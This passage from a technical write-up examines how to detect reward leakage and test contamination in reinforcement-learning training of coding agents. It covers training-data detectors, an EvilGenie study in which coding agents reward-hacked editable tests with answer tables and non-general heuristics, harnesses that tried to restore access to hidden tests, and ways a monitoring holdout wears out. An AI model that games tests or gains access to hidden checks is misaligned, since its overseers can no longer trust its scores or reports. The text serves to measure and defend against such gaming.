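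In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) blank out key information in a problem and in similar problems, then compare how the model's internal representations change at each layer. They expect a memorised problem's representation to shift more than those of similar problems when key information is removed, and to vary less when only the wording changes.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes ADRA+, a detector that trains the model further. It gives the model the start of a text and rewards continuations that match the real one. Texts from the original training data should be easier for the model to reconstruct.

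The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training problem above a random other problem. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Data | How the model had trained on the problems | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Average of four sets, two models | Reinforcement learning | 0.70 and 0.64 |
| LaRA | Three released models | Reinforcement learning | 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 |
| ADRA+ | AIME problems | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.859 |
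| ADRA+ | Olympiad problems | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.705 |

The highest figure is the least relevant to leakage through rewards, because Yin and colleagues trained the model on the AIME problems by supervised fine-tuning. ADRA+ uses reinforcement learning only to detect training data. Differences between years may also have helped it identify the training problems, which came from 2021–2024, while the others came from 2025. On the Olympiad problems, which were divided at random, ADRA+ did little better than the 0.703 reached by a simple comparison with a reference model.

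LaRA's test has a similar weakness. Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from each model's training set with 30 from AIME 2026, so a detector could succeed partly by telling the sources apart. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the AIME problems, LaRA detected between 4% and 46% of the training problems, depending on the model. LaRA also needs access to the model's internal representations, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

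Self-Critique had a cleaner comparison, but two of its four sets had only 30 problems each. On a logic set with 100 problems, the 95% interval for the first model ran from 0.56 to 0.76. Tao and colleagues did not test code and warn that the signal may look different there because a programming problem can have many valid solutions.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would only show which problems were in the run, which the developer already knows. It would not measure a test leak. If two policies train on the same problems, one with a fixed test suite and the other with fresh tests at every visit, the detector should flag the problems for both, although only the first policy could have fitted particular tests.

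### Judges and code audits

A language model can also read the finished programs and look for cheating. *EvilGenie* compared this method with held-out tests. Three commercial coding agents worked on 154 contest problems and could read and edit most of the tests, but a random 30%, up to ten per problem, were held out.

*EvilGenie* found fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classed seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics that did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. GPT-5, used as a judge, raised only one false alarm and had no known misses on problems with sound tests. *EvilGenie* concludes that held-out tests added very little beyond the judge.

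That result applies mainly to explicit hacks, such as a table of test answers, which are easy to spot in the code. *EvilGenie* puts heuristic solutions in a separate category, and a leak through rewards is more likely to produce programs like those. The program that starts from a best sum of 0 contains no suspicious line, and a judge would probably take it for an ordinary bug. GPT-5 missed two hacks, both on problems with a faulty test. As the judge, it could not see the tests and may have taken the deliberately wrong answers for mistakes. Comparing the halves of a split suite can measure leakage without establishing why any single program is wrong, because ordinary bugs cause failures in both halves equally often on average.

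An audit of the training system can check for a different kind of leak, in which the agent gets direct access to the hidden tests. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent while another model rewrote its harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and passes it the results. A rewritten harness could have shown the agent the hidden tests. The researchers inspected the five new harnesses accepted during their main run and found no access to the tests. In a separate search, their automatic check rejected all six proposed harnesses for trying to restore access.

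Chen and colleagues say that this inspection does not rule out other channels. The reward was one such channel. It gave partial credit for the share of hidden tests passed, and the run's settings imply about 18 rewards per training task. Using half of the hidden tests for the reward and holding out the other half would have measured leakage both through the reward and through direct exposure to the tests, since showing the agent tests from the reward half would also have widened the gap between its scores on the two halves.

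### How the monitor wears out

The monitoring half stays independent only while nobody acts on its results. Suppose the developer saves ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score on the monitoring half. If the ten are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 0.6 points, luck will make the highest score about 0.9 points too high on average. The measured gap will then understate the leak by the same amount.

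Stopping the run when the gap widens, or adjusting the reward until the gap narrows, leaks information about the monitoring half in the same way. Each such decision adds to the transcript, so the error bound for a reused holdout grows. A rule like REUSE, which reveals only the candidate it promotes, slows this growth but does not stop it.

*CoHARL* includes an example of how to report such data. In one archived run, the researchers tracked the policy on 32 development tasks that also belonged to a larger set of 110 monitored tasks. They describe the scores as development monitoring and do not treat them as an independent test curve.

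To choose checkpoints and still measure the leak, a developer can divide each suite into three equal parts instead of two. The first part supplies the reward, the second guides decisions during the run, and the developer runs the third only on the final checkpoint. With 60 tests per problem, each part still has 20.
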